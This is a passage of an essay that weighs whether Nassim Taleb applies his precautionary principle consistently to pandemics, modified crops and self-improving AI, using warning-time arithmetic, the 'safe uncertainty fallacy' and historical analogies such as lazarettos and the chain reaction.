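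Suppose that the outbreak gets permanently out of hand at 10,000 infections. It reaches that point after about 20 days, so *W* is 20 days. Since *R* is 30 days, waiting fails. The outbreak grows so fast that detecting it at 10 infections instead of 100 would give the government only about ten more days, which helps no more than responding ten days sooner.

The real count in January 2020 rose even faster. Soon after Chatham House reported more than 500 cases, *What Makes This Coronavirus Different* (2020) put the count at more than 4,500. Some of the rise may have come from doctors finding earlier infections.

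Uncertainty about how fast an outbreak spreads makes waiting riskier. If the doubling time is equally likely to be two days or four, it averages three. But after 30 days there are either about 3.3 million infections or about 18,000, an average of more than 1.6 million, which is 16 times the figure for a steady three days. Norman and colleagues meant this when they wrote that almost all the uncertainty about an outbreak tends to make the problem worse.

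For AI, neither *W* nor *R* is known. Irreversible harm might come months after AI first automates AI research if better software is enough, or many years after if progress still depends on slow experiments and new chip factories. It might also never come. A company could stop its own project in a day, but governments would have to agree that there was a danger, write rules and enforce them on companies that preferred to continue. *R* also includes the time people spend arguing over whether the evidence is clear, and they are already arguing over how much AI speeds up AI research.

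Even a simple response can take a long time. Taleb complained to Ferriss that the United States did not test travellers at its borders until 13 months into the pandemic, although border quarantine is centuries old. If constraints on AI took as long, waiting for a warning would be safe only if the warning came more than 13 months before the harm.

Taleb has also described a case in which waiting produced useful evidence. He was wary of the Covid vaccines at first but accepted them after about a billion doses. He reasoned that an illness that takes ten years to appear on average shows up much sooner in some people, so doctors monitoring so many people would soon see the first cases. Suppose a vaccine eventually harmed one person in 100,000, after exponentially distributed delays averaging ten years. Among a billion people, 10,000 would fall ill, about 250 of them within three months of vaccination.

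Close observation of widely used AI could reveal rare faults early in the same way, but it does not help if the first failure can spread to everyone. The method works for vaccines because one person's side effect does not cause anybody else's, so doctors have time to learn from the first cases.

Another of Taleb's examples suggests how to shorten *R*. He admires the lazarettos, quarantine stations that states once used to keep plague out. Travellers between the Ottoman and Austrian empires waited seven days in one direction and nine in the other, and longer if they had come from India. Officials applied these rules at the first hint of disease, which they could do because the rules and stations already existed. Governments could likewise decide in advance what constraints to impose on AI and which sign would trigger them.

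That would fit Taleb's willingness to accept constraints once AI can automate AI research, but it is harder to reconcile with his remark that "you can't put constraints ahead of time on research". He can still support preparing constraints if he meant only that nobody should enforce them before the sign appears. But if he meant that people should not even prepare, his advice about AI is worse than his advice about plague.

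### Speculation and the "safe uncertainty fallacy"

Taleb told Walker that they were "talking speculatively", and his passage in *The Black Swan* about the difficulty of predicting the wheel supports that caution. Häggström cited the passage in November 2026 to argue against Anandi Hattiangadi, not Taleb. He reads Taleb as asking only for humility about predictions, and thinks Hattiangadi wrongly treats the same observation as a reason to dismiss a danger.

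Häggström gives examples of what Hattiangadi's argument would rule out. Economists could not forecast growth, because much of it will come from inventions that nobody can yet describe. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Häggström argues that, by Hattiangadi's standard, Rutherford was right to dismiss the possibility and the August 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic weapons had no rational basis.

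That history also shows why waiting for a demonstration can be dangerous. Scientists first achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. Anyone waiting for the demonstration would have had less than three years to act, during a war, and would not have known it had happened because the work was secret.

Taleb sounds like Hattiangadi when he calls self-improving AI speculative. But she concludes that people should not be concerned, while he said that if AI could improve itself, "Let's worry about it."

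Scott Alexander uses the term "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" for the mistake of saying that a situation is completely uncertain and concluding that "it'll be fine". His Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* criticizes the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee what AI will bring and that society should go ahead with it.

Alexander looked for a better version of Cowen's argument and rejected the three he considered. The first holds that inventions have never wiped out humanity, so this one probably won't. Alexander answers that one can choose another comparison, such as the times when a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor. The second gives extinction a 1% chance because it is only one of a hundred possible outcomes. Alexander responds by imagining a hundred-mile alien starship approaching the Earth. One could list dozens of harmless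 reasons for its visit, but adding to the list would not make the ship safer. The third assumes that anything unproven has no chance of happening. Alexander recalls doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could pass between people, although nobody had studied the question.

Taleb has long opposed this fallacy. He told Ferriss that he once shared a stage with the British politician David Cameron and argued that doubts about climate models were a reason to stop polluting. The next day, he said, about 20 newspaper articles called him a climate denier, because they quoted his doubts and left out his conclusion.

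Taleb does not commit the fallacy in its plain form when he talks about AI. He gives reasons for thinking the danger is remote, such as the number of steps AI would need to become autonomous and the ease of switching off a computer. These reasons may be poor, but they are claims about AI, and he did not promise that everything would be fine. Unlike Cowen, he wants constraints if AI begins to improve itself.

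Taleb comes closer to the fallacy when he treats the lack of a demonstration as a reason to put off constraints. He might distinguish between dangers that have been observed and those that have only been predicted. Astronomers can see the starship in Alexander's example, just as doctors could see the virus in January 2020, and only its effects are unknown. To Taleb, self-improving AI in 2024 was more like a ship that someone predicted would arrive one day. A prediction can reasonably cause less alarm than a sighting, but anyone who expects little time between the sighting and the landing should prepare before the sighting.

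Alexander also recommends estimating the probability of the danger, and he put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%. Taleb would object, since he told Walker that a probability means nothing apart from the gain or loss attached to it. But that view makes his position on AI harder to defend, because extinction is the largest possible loss, and he himself holds that even a small chance of such a loss matters.

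### Three possible verdicts

The record does not support the harshest charge against Taleb, which is that he holds contradictory principles, requiring developers to prove safety for crops but critics to prove danger for AI. He never told Walker that critics of a technology generally have to prove their case, or that large benefits make a risk of ruin acceptable. He kept the framework's fat-tails requirement and exempted AI research on the same grounds as crop research. He would contradict himself if AI clearly began to multiply and he still opposed restraining it, or if he argued that the profits from AI justified a risk of ruin.

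The most charitable reading is that Taleb applies one principle to different facts. Viruses and crops could reproduce, whereas self-improving AI was still an idea. This explains much of the difference in his positions, including why he called for action within weeks of the first reports of an outbreak but saw no urgency about AI.

But the difference in facts does not explain why he demands a demonstration. His rule requires only a suspected risk, and he did not say why the suspicion about AI does not count. He could have called it too far-fetched, as he and his co-authors did with the idea that scratching one's nose might end life on Earth. He did call the robot takeover a stretch of the imagination, but when Walker suggested that AI might automate AI research, he asked to see it first and did not say that it was impossible or even unlikely. He did not ask to see a modified crop cause a catastrophe,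 and in January 2020 he did not wait to learn how deadly the virus was.

The record therefore best supports a verdict between the other two. Taleb has one principle, but he has not explained why he demands more evidence for AI than for crops or viruses. He contradicts himself only if he has no good reason for the difference. He could argue that self-improving AI is too unlikely to count as a genuine suspicion, or that people would have a long warning and could act in time. He was answering unscripted questions, so he may have had such a reason and not thought to give it.
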